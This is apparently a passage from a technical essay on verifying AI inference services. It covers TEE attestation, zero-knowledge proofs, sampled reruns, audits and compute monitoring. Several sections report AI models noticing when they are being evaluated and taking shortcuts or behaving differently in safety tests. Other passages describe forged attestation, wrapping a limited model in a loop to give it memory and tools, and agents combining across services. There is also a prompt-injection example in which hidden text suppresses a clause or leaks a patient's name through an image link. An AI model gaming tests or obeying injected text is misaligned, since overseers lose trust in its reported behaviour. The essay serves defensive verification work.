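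The clinic then has to trust the cloud company's physical security and the certificates it issues. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This argument is convincing if the summariser's provider is a small company renting from a large one, but much less so if the provider owns the data centre, as a cloud company selling its own model does, because the company under suspicion would be issuing the certificate.

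Governments could undermine attestation even when the cloud company is honest. The Ritual essay notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and usually bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. The essay speculates that governments could also force chip makers to hand over signing keys. A state that distrusts the country where the chip maker or the data centre is based would have little reason to rely on either signature.

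Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, takes a more modest view of confidential computing. In a passage the essay quotes, Glaze calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties, and sees the technology as valuable because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. That may satisfy a clinic worried about court orders, but it doesn't prove anything about a provider that runs its own machines.

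The design also isn't widely available. Its prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google's cloud, and AMD's hardware lacks the extra registers the design needs. According to the essay, written in the first half of 2026, Amazon and Microsoft already signed evidence that a machine was in their cloud, but Google did not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which shares the paper's name, uses human witnesses instead. They confirm that a particular hosting company controls a particular chip, and the alliance adds the chip to a shared register after a majority vote. According to the essay, only this basic level was in operation, with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring still to come. A customer has to trust the witnesses and the voting members, so it matters who they are. Phala, one of the companies behind the alliance, sells TEE services itself.

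### An endorsement from the owner

In a simpler method, the owner signs a list of its machines' chips. Every major server TEE has a unique chip identifier that appears in its evidence or in the chip maker's certificates. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs the identifier of each machine it keeps in a secure place, and the verifier checks that the chip behind the attestation report has a signed identifier.

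The check works even against an attacker who has stolen a key from another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation never endorsed. In tests on Intel hardware, the check added about 5 milliseconds. *TEE Anchor* contrasts this with the 300 to 550 milliseconds a TPM takes to produce its evidence.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way but cover only Intel's TEEs. The Ritual essay found that the tools were not yet available, but by September 2026 Intel was shipping them with its attestation software, according to *TEE Anchor*. AMD's alternative signing key hides the chip's identity but at least shows which cloud company a report comes from.

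An endorsement moves the clinic's trust to whoever signs it. If a hospital group endorses servers in its own building, its clinics can tell that they have reached those servers. But if the summariser's provider endorses its own machines, the clinic has only the provider's word that nobody has opened them, which is the kind of promise attestation was meant to replace.

An outside body could sign the endorsements instead. An auditor might inspect a machine, confirm its chip identifier and vouch for it for six months, and a regulator could do the same for a whole data centre. For the overseer of 200 automatically written services, its employer's endorsement would probably be enough, because the AI agents it distrusts can't reach the hardware. This holds only if the agents can't use the endorsement key either.

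### Revoking a stolen key

Once a chip maker learns that someone has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. An owner can also withdraw its endorsement of a chip. *TEE Anchor* predicts that this will be quicker, because the owner doesn't have to report the theft and wait for the chip maker to act.

But a key can be revoked only after somebody notices the theft. The verifier can't distinguish a forged report from a real one, and a provider that extracts its own key has no reason to tell anyone. Revocation therefore helps much more against an outside thief than against a dishonest owner. The clinic has to trust that whoever discovers a theft will report it and that the chip maker or owner will act.

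Customers could look for one warning sign themselves by comparing the chip identifiers in their reports. A server like the summariser's reaches full speed at a few dozen simultaneous requests, so if thousands appear to come from one chip at the same moment, that chip is probably signing for other machines. The provider could avoid suspicion by extracting keys from more servers, which would raise its costs. Customers can't make this check if the reports are signed with AMD's alternative key.

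A design flaw is harder to deal with than a single stolen key. A verifier can refuse the Milan family and still accept newer AMD processors, but refusing every server vulnerable to TEE.fail or DDRop would rule out nearly all current hardware that could run the summariser.

### Chips from two makers

Requiring signatures from two manufacturers seems safer because an attacker would have to forge both. Apple requires this for some parts of its system in Google's cloud, and the summariser already has reports from Intel and NVIDIA.

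TEE.fail shows why checking two signatures may be no safer than checking one. The GPU's report was genuine, but the only evidence tying it to the machine came from the Intel side, which the researchers had already broken. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers explaining that NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

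A second maker's chip helps only if it independently confirms either the software or the machine's location. A TPM with the cloud company's certificate confirms the location. The two makers' products must also have different weaknesses, and the customer has to trust that they do. DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, so an owner could attack both with the same inexpensive board.

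Another option is to run the service on two machines, one from each maker and each with a different operator, and compare the results. The Ritual essay explains that this strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. If both machines are expected to give identical summaries, one honest operator is enough to expose a switch to the 35 GB model. But two operators now have the medical file, and either could leak it. The comparison therefore suits published court rulings better than patient records.

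### Seals and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to make any opening visible afterwards; it doesn't have to keep the owner out. The regulator could inspect a server, confirm that nobody has fitted an interposer, record the chip identifiers and seal the case. Inspectors would return periodically, sometimes unannounced, to check the seals. The Proof of Cloud Alliance lists tamper-evident radio tags as one way to register a machine.

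The first inspection matters most, because someone may have added an interposer before the machine arrived. If a seal is later found broken, the regulator should permanently stop accepting that chip's signatures, even if the inside of the server looks normal. An attacker can extract a key with TEE.fail in minutes, and the key keeps working after the attacker removes the interposer and closes the case.

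This is expensive because memory modules fail and technicians have to replace them. In a data centre with thousands of servers, inspectors might have to attend repairs every day. A broken seal also goes unnoticed until somebody checks it. If inspectors come every three months, a provider could break a seal the day after a visit and serve false reports until the next one. A sensor that reports an opening immediately would be better. Seals also don't prevent attacks that need only software.

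The customer has to trust the inspectors and the maker of the seals. Two states checking an agreement may find this easier than trusting a chip maker or cloud company in the other's territory, because each can send its own inspectors and put its own seal on the same case.

Manufacturers could also build tamper protection into the hardware. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is adding protection to the back of the silicon, apparently in its Versal programmable chips and not in the EPYC processors that run confidential virtual machines. Even on EPYC, this protection would not stop an interposer, which attaches to the memory outside the chip.

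More ambitious designs are years away. The Ritual essay describes research on a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The project is due to take four years, and a complete TEE from the same research initiative still needs a feasibility study.

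## Verifying inference without trusted hardware

A provider with an extracted signing key can produce a valid attestation report for any software, so a customer may want evidence about the model that doesn't depend on a chip. The provider can supply a mathematical proof, a second party can rerun some of the requests, or the customer can run statistical tests on the answers. All three methods address the first claim about the summariser, that the 140 GB model wrote every summary.

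### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the secret is the weights, and the statement is that the weights behind a published commitment, given this document and this instruction, produce this output. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
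2. The clinic sends a document and gets its summary.
3. The provider repeats the calculation, records the intermediate results and commits to that record too.
4. The provider hashes its commitments to get random challenges, which determine what it has to show about the record. It can't choose convenient challenges or change the record afterwards.
5. The clinic's software checks the resulting proof against the commitment to the weights, the document and the summary.

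Freivalds' algorithm, a classic way to check matrix multiplication, shows why a random challenge can be much cheaper than redoing the work. To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, pick a column of random numbers r and test whether

`A(Br) = Cr`

In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong product C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the test takes about 200 million. Proof systems for AI apply related ideas to a whole model and also hide the weights.

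The clinic has to trust the checking program, but not a chip maker or the host operator. As with a root hash, somebody also has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

The proof can also expose an instruction that the provider secretly added to the prompt. The clinic checks the proof against the full input it supplies, so the provider generally could not produce a valid proof for a summary generated from an altered prompt.

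### FlashProve and the tokens it covers

Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that added as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to generate a single token.

Anthropic and its academic and industry partners have made proofs of inference much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The computation FlashProve needs grows with the number of parameters used per token, not the total, and the proof also covers the model's choice of which parameters to use.

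The results below come from one H100 with 24 CPU cores, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request on its own | 58 seconds |
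| Proving 24 requests together | 223 seconds |
| Size of each proof | About 19 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on different hardware to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check.

FlashProve's advertised speed of about 110 tokens a second counts all 1,024 tokens in each request's window. The test covered 24 such windows in 223 seconds. In the main test, each proof verified only one output token, the first after the prompt, by showing that the committed model gave it the highest score at that position. FlashProve therefore verified about one output token every nine seconds.

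The team also tried verifying every token of the reply and reported no measurable change in proving time. The speed was about 39 tokens a second, counting only those in the reply. A customer should check exactly what a proof covers, because if it covers only one token, the provider could compute the first word of a summary with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one.

Proving took about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference overall, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was the time vLLM spent processing the prompts of the same requests, running an 8-bit version of the model on eight H100s. Because proofs take so long, the provider sends its answer first and proves it later. A doctor could therefore act on a false summary before the check fails.

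Three limits would keep the summariser from using FlashProve today:

- **Context length.** The prompt and reply together can be at most 1,024 tokens. A 30,000-token contract is about 30 times too long.
- **Arithmetic.** The proof covers exact integer calculations, so the team converted Maverick's 4-bit weights into an integer model. A service that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic can get a slightly different result, which an honest provider then couldn't prove.
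- **Decoding.** The tested proof shows that a token had the highest score. Many services instead choose at random among the likely tokens, and the highest-scoring one often loses.

Even without the context limit, proofs would be slow. If the summariser's model uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, it does about four times as much work per token as Maverick. At a quarter of Maverick's proving speed, one H100 would take about 20 minutes to prove inference on a 30,000-token contract, and probably longer, because some of a model's work grows faster than the length of its input.

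Other developers are working on the context limit. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the start-up Attestable, whose system accepts about 16,000 tokens but also needs integers for matrix multiplication. Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

The software needs review too. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wrote computer-checkable proofs of its main security guarantees in the language Lean. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them. The program that generates the proofs hasn't been formally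 verified. A bug in it shouldn't make a false proof pass if the checking program is correct, but it could leak information about the weights.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

Rerunning a request takes about as much compute as answering it once, so an auditor can check a small sample of requests with little compute. Two runs can produce different text even when the provider is honest, so the auditor can't just test whether the outputs match.

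Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always takes the highest-scoring token. One source of such differences is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256:

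```
(256 + 1) + 1 = 256
256 + (1 + 1) = 258
```

A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling together. Different splits can give different results, though usually only by a tiny amount. If two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output may then differ.

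To allow for this, the auditor can run the model over the document and the provider's summary together, then check the score of each token in the summary. At temperature 0, each token in an honest summary should have the highest score or one very close to it. If the service chooses tokens at random, the provider and the auditor can agree on the random numbers beforehand so the auditor can repeat the choices.

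Suppose the provider uses the 35 GB model for 1% of its requests, and an auditor reruns 300 requests chosen at random. If each rerun reliably detects the smaller model, the chance of catching the provider at least once is

`1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%`

The total number of requests hardly affects the chance of detection as long as it is much larger than 300. If the provider cheats on only 0.1% of requests, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. The provider must also deliver its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

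Random checks across the whole service offer little protection against a provider that singles out one customer. If the provider cheats on only five of the clinic's requests, out of a million across the service, 300 checks have about a 0.15% chance of finding one. The clinic should therefore have its own requests checked. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, an honest provider has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks, so a single failure should lead to more checks before anyone accuses the provider.

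The auditor needs the weights and has to read the documents. If the weights are public, the clinic can hire an auditor it trusts or do the audit itself. AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, is for providers that keep their weights secret. It also audits fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's data.

AFTune divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. The service answers requests on ordinary GPUs, saves the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later, the customer picks blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side reruns only those blocks and compares the results with the saved values, within a tolerance for rounding. A widely available CPU TEE is enough because it never has to hold the whole model. Jin and colleagues report modest overhead.

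When the weights are secret, AFTune greatly reduces the TEE's work, but the customer still relies on its attestation report. A forged report could therefore defeat AFTune, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of their threat model.

Checking single blocks instead of whole requests makes it harder to catch tampering confined to a few blocks. The 35 GB version has different weights throughout, so rerunning almost any block should reveal it if the tolerance is tight enough. But suppose an 80-layer model is divided into 20 blocks, and the provider tampers with only one block in 1% of requests. An auditor who checks one random block in each of 300 requests then has about a 14% chance of catching it.

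Other methods avoid both a TEE and a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of its calculation with a hash tree, then opens entries along random paths through the record. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B. Because the method checks only a sample of the record, it may miss a small change.

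*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute on data that none of them can read in full. One of its two protocols was about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama-2-7B. According to the paper, the protocols do not give the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof.

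### Testing the answers alone

In a black-box test, the customer sends prompts to the service and compares its answers with those of the genuine model, without needing the provider's help. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025), a study of providers that secretly substitute cheaper models, found that text-only tests had trouble detecting subtle changes, such as a version of the same model with more coarsely rounded weights, and providers that substituted only some of the time. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to tokens worked better, but many services don't reveal them.

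Occasional substitution is hard to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model starts 60% of its summaries with "The", and the 35 GB version 57%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 2,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the smaller model, the gap shrinks to 0.3 percentage points and the test needs about 200,000 answers, because the number required scales with the inverse square of the gap.

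Newer tests get more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) scores the service's answer to each prompt and ranks it among answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, all ranks should be equally common across prompts. The method works with ordinary-looking prompts, so the provider can't easily recognise a test and use the right model to answer it.

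But the customer still needs a genuine copy of the model to compare with. If the weights are secret, the customer can compare the service's answers only with the provider's own earlier ones. This might reveal a change of model, but not a substitution that was there from the start. Anthropic says that judging a model by its output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good.

### Storage, tools and outbound connections

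None of these methods tests the summariser's other three claims. All three could be false even if the provider ran the right model on every request and passed every proof, rerun and statistical test. Regulators would face a similar gap if they used proofs, as Anthropic suggests they could, to confirm that a company's chips are serving a model as declared and not training a stronger one. 孙 notes that such proofs show only that the declared work took place, so the company could be training another model at the same time.

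Some of these methods would contradict the no-memory claim. FlashProve generates its proof after the answer, from a full record of the request, so the provider has to keep that record until the proof is finished. AFTune saves values derived from the document. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, those values would take about 0.5 GB at each block boundary for a 30,000-token contract, or about 10 GB across 20 blocks. The clinic could avoid the conflict by running its checks on invented medical files, as long as the provider can't tell them from real ones.

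| Method | What a pass shows | Main cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A machine loaded the approved program, weights and limits | From under 1% to more than a third of throughput, plus code review | The chip makers, the reviewers and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the tokens covered | 70 to 95 times the GPU time in FlashProve's tests | The checking program, and whoever linked the commitment to the model |
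| Rerunning a sample | The provider probably didn't swap the model often | About one extra run for each request checked | The auditor, or a TEE if the weights are secret |
| Black-box test | The test found no difference from the reference | From hundreds to many thousands of test prompts | The source of the reference answers |

For the clinic, rerunning a sample is probably the most useful addition to attestation. A stolen signing key wouldn't help the provider make the 35 GB model's answers match the full model's. If the answers don't match, the clinic also has reason to doubt the attestation report, including the limits it lists on memory, tools and connections. Reruns wouldn't expose a provider that forged its reports only to keep documents, because it could still run the right model. They therefore add most when the main worry is that the provider has substituted a cheaper model.

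A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when a few answers matter a lot and the two sides can't agree on a chip maker to trust. Once proof systems can handle a full grant proposal, an appeals board that needs to know which model scored one could accept the GPU time a proof takes. Two states checking each other's declared use of a model could use proofs for a small sample of outputs, without trusting chips from either country.

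## What a passed check leaves unproved about a service's limits

If nobody has tampered with the hardware, the reviewers have read the code correctly and all 14 of the clinic's checks pass, the clinic knows which program, weights and limits are on the machine that will read its file. It still doesn't know whether the summaries will be accurate, what other software will do with them, or whether the provider runs the same model elsewhere without the limits.

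### Identity and behaviour

Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from the hash of its weights. Changing one bit of the 140 GB file changes the hash completely but most likely leaves the summaries the same. The 35 GB version also has a different hash, and its summaries may be slightly worse or much worse. The clinic therefore can't tell from their hashes whether two models behave alike.

The three limits don't make up for this. Suppose a supplier hides a line of white text in a contract that tells the model to leave out the penalty clause, and the model does so. The summariser keeps no copy, calls no tool and opens no connection, but the customer gets a misleading summary.

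The best way to address what a passed check leaves unproved is to test the model and attest to the result. As *AViD Workshop 2026* explains, an auditor or user could then tell whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

The test itself raises a problem of trust, because the auditor could copy the provider's weights, and the provider could train the model to pass if it saw the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE, where neither side can see the other's files.

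### Attestable Audits, step by step

Applied to the summariser, their procedure would go as follows:

1. **Convert the model, if necessary.** A TEE starts from a public image. After checking its attestation report, the provider encrypts the 140 GB of weights so that only this TEE can read them. Code in the TEE produces a smaller version, hashes both files and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other. The provider gets the smaller version back, encrypted.
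2. **Run the audit.** The provider sends its encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. The test runs in a sandbox, so that a malicious test or model can't interfere with the code that takes the measurements. Only one overall result comes out. The TEE signs it together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
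3. **Serve customers.** Another TEE downloads the statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation report. It stops if the weights it receives don't match the audited hash. With each answer, it returns a signed record like the one in Duddu and He's design, with the test result added.

The clinic can't read the questions either, so somebody it trusts has to confirm that they test something useful. In the paper, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy, the clinic can use the signed records to prove to the regulator that an audited model wrote it, which suggests that the audit missed a fault. The procedure also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

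The conversion step lets a provider audit the small version of a model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the small one is a good approximation. The signed statement proves where the small version came from, but not that the two behave alike.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and rounded each weight to 4 bits so the model would fit. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. For comparison, they ran the same rounded model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

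| Result | TEE, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that its method costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio compares the plain four-core CPU with the GPU. At the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

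Most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The TEE was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. A test of a million tokens would take more than six days at the TEE's speed and less than an hour and a half at the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that have a confidential mode. That looks high compared with benchmarks of such GPUs, which lost between less than 1% and 39% of their throughput.

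Small differences in score may be due to chance. The same rounded model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on three machines because it chose its tokens partly at random. The provider can't secretly repeat the audit and publish only the best run, because the auditor has to encrypt the test for each new TEE and can count the runs.

The gap between the rounded and the 16-bit model is larger, particularly on summaries. The paper attributes it to the rounding and to a difference in how much text each model could take in. A score for one version doesn't apply to the other, so the summariser's auditor should test the full 140 GB of weights in the same measured image that customers use, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The weights fit on one B200, so the conversion step isn't needed.

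### Property attestation on a GPU

*PAL*M* does this kind of work on faster hardware, an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. It uses *property attestation*, which lets a checker learn whether something has a certain property, for example whether a model reached a required score, without seeing the confidential files. A trusted authority supplies the reference values that correspond to the property.

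Measured code in the confidential virtual machine carries out an operation, hashes its inputs and outputs, and adds the GPU's evidence. Intel's report then covers all of these. The operation can be a test, dataset preparation, a round of training, the rounding of a model's weights or a chat. An auditor can request the evidence once, and any number of customers can check it later.

Large datasets may not fit in protected memory, and training software often reads their records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same value for the same records in any order. It measures each record as the program reads it, so the host can't swap in a different one afterwards.

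The overhead was under 11% for common operations. The paper's standard is low overhead compared with confidential computing in the same environment, so this would add to the overhead of confidential mode. The researchers also used Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, to confirm that the protocol keeps its guarantees. Their threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

### Models that recognise a test

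A test result covers only the cases tested. Suppose the summariser's model reports the payment deadline correctly in all 500 test contracts. A model that misses 0.6% of deadlines would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, since 0.994^500 ≈ 5%. It would miss about 6,000 deadlines in a million contracts. Even this estimate assumes that the test contracts resemble the ones customers upload.

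Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models, Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

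The evidence is mixed on whether noticing a test changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

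*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but explaining what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect explanations shifted the results in opposite directions.

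An attested score may be too high or too low, and the auditor often can't tell which. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a choice, but gave little or no estimate of how its behaviour changed.

Attestation can't help here, because a model that behaves well only in tests has the same hash in the test and in the live service. The auditor can instead make the tests harder to recognise, which should be easier for a summariser than for an agent. The studies above mostly put agents in staged situations with some temptation or obstacle, whereas a test contract can look exactly like a customer's. The auditor can also send test contracts through the live service, mixed in with ordinary requests.

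The builder could also score real summaries by adding a scoring program to the measured image and letting it release only weekly totals, such as the share of summaries that left out a deadline. Nobody would have to read the documents. But the totals would come from customers' files, so the provider would have to add an exception to its no-memory claim.

### Memory and tools from outside

Schnabl and colleagues guard against leftover data more strictly than the summariser does. They start a fresh enclave for each user session, with zeroed RAM and no permanent storage. The service's answers still leave the enclave, and the caller can do anything with them.

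A caller could run a program like this on its own computer:

```
notes = the task
repeat:
    answer = summariser(notes)
    notes  = notes + answer
    if answer asks for a web search:
        notes = notes + results of that search
```

The summariser stores nothing and runs no searches. The caller's program saves every answer, carries out the searches, and sends the saved answers and search results back in the next request. The combined system therefore has a memory and a search tool, but adding them doesn't change the summariser's attestation report.

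The measured instruction, "Summarise this document", makes it slightly harder for a caller to give the model a different task. The caller would have to write the task as a document, perhaps a memo that ends by asking which search to do next. Many models follow instructions in text they are asked to summarise, and a reviewer can't tell from the code how often this one would.

PAL*M comes closest to covering this case because it can attest to chat sessions. Signed evidence about a session could show that the model had received earlier questions and answers as input. The evidence wouldn't help if the caller pasted an old answer into what looked like a new document.

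The builder can make the service less useful as a component of a larger system by narrowing its output. If it returned only one of eight labels, such as "lease" or "loan", each answer would carry at most 3 bits of information. A 100-character command takes up about 700 bits, so the caller would need more than 230 requests to get one. But a summariser has to return sentences, and capping their length helps only slightly, because a 500-word summary has plenty of room for plans and commands.

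Removing links from the output is more worthwhile, because the customer's own software can break a limit by accident. Suppose a malicious document gets the model to include an image link in the summary whose web address contains a patient's name. If the clinic's viewer loads images automatically, it sends the name to whoever runs that website. The summariser has opened no connection, and every claim about it is still true. The clinic can prevent the leak by displaying summaries as plain text.

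The clinic knows what its own software does with a summary, but the overseer of 200 automatically written services may not know how each service's output is used. One AI agent could deploy a summariser with no tools, and another could deploy a small program that runs commands and contains no model. Each would pass a review of its own limits, but if the two can exchange messages, together they form an agent that can run commands. The overseer therefore has to control which services can call each other, as well as what each one can do.

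### Attesting the calling program

The summariser could require an attestation report from each caller and answer only programs on an approved list, which would be part of its measured image. Reviewers would check that each approved program only shows the summary on a screen and then discards it, so the loop above couldn't run on that program.

But if another program can type into the calling program and read its screen, that program can run the loop, and it would need attestation too. However far the provider extends the check, the text eventually reaches a person or a machine outside it. A person could paste the summary into the next request by hand. This is slow, perhaps a few dozen steps an hour, but no measurement rules it out.

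Attesting callers makes the most sense when one organisation controls all of them. The overseer could treat the 200 services as one system, let them communicate only with each other through a measured gateway, and enforce the limits on memory, tools and network access at that gateway. This setup resembles the measured wrapper in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, but contains a group of services instead of one agent. Notes stored in one service would then count as memory for the whole group.

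It suits a public service much less well. Every clinic would need hardware that can attest to its own software, and somebody would have to review that software and approve each update. The provider would also gain a veto over how customers use their own summaries. Most customers have no reason to accept this, since the limits protect them from the provider.

### Copies on other machines

An attestation report is evidence that at least one machine runs the summariser within its limits. It isn't evidence about any other machine. In logical terms, these are different statements:

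```
shown        there is a machine that runs weights W within the limits
not shown    every machine that runs weights W does so within the limits
```

A second copy of the weights is easy to make, since 140 GB takes less than two minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit network connection. The provider could then connect that copy to a web browser and a command line on another server, and the first server's reports would not change.

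This hardly matters to the clinic, because a copy elsewhere never receives the clinic's files. The problem is much harder for a regulator that wants to know whether a company uses a model only within certain limits, and for two states that have agreed on such limits.

Key services can stop a customer or a cloud company from making a copy of the model without the limits, but they can't stop the provider, which had the weights before they were encrypted. Nor can they prevent such copies when the weights are public. Schnabl and colleagues also leave open the possibility that users could extract a model by sending it prompts.

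A regulator has to list every computer that could run the model and establish what each one is doing, because it can't search directly for copies that are files on a disk and give no outward sign. Missing a single machine invalidates the conclusion. The regulator also has to account for each machine the whole time, since a server that runs the summariser at nine o'clock can load something else at ten.

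The number of computers that could run a copy depends on the model. The 35 GB version of the summariser's model would run on a well-equipped desktop computer, and nobody could list them all. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. These models need large groups of specialised chips, which are easier to count. Limits on copies are therefore more realistic for the largest models than for one like the summariser's. The overseer of the 200 services is also in a fairly good position, because its employer presumably knows which machines it owns and can stop them from running unapproved software.

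### What research on AI agreements proposes

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may refuse to sign an agreement they can't verify. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn an agreement's goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that the mechanisms differ in maturity.

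Much of the recent work concerns *inference-only verification*, which Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines as showing that the monitored computers do nothing except run permitted models. The methods could include rerunning a sample of requests or checking zero-knowledge proofs, together with measures to account for undeclared computation. This might support a pause on training. Lui thinks the field should not focus on it exclusively, because checking that training stays within agreed restrictions, though arguably harder, would let some training continue.

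*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't depend on accurate reports from the operator's chips. Physical taps are placed on the network cables of the operator's servers. The operator commits to a record of its workloads and keeps the readable data. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the operator must enter the data for them into a secure environment. That environment reruns the work and discloses only what both sides have agreed to.

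For the summariser, a tap could reveal a request that the provider never declared, or a server that kept contacting websites. But, like FlashProve and AFTune, the design requires the operator to store data from each request, which contradicts the no-memory claim. A regulator would have to exempt services that handle private documents, allow them to keep encrypted copies for a fixed period, or find another way to check them.

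Sensors can provide evidence without any stored documents. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around a GPU's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one. A statistical model learned to recognize permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else, without needing examples of prohibited work.

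The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to estimate the rate well. If that rate held for each of 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day and would need a way to combine or filter them.

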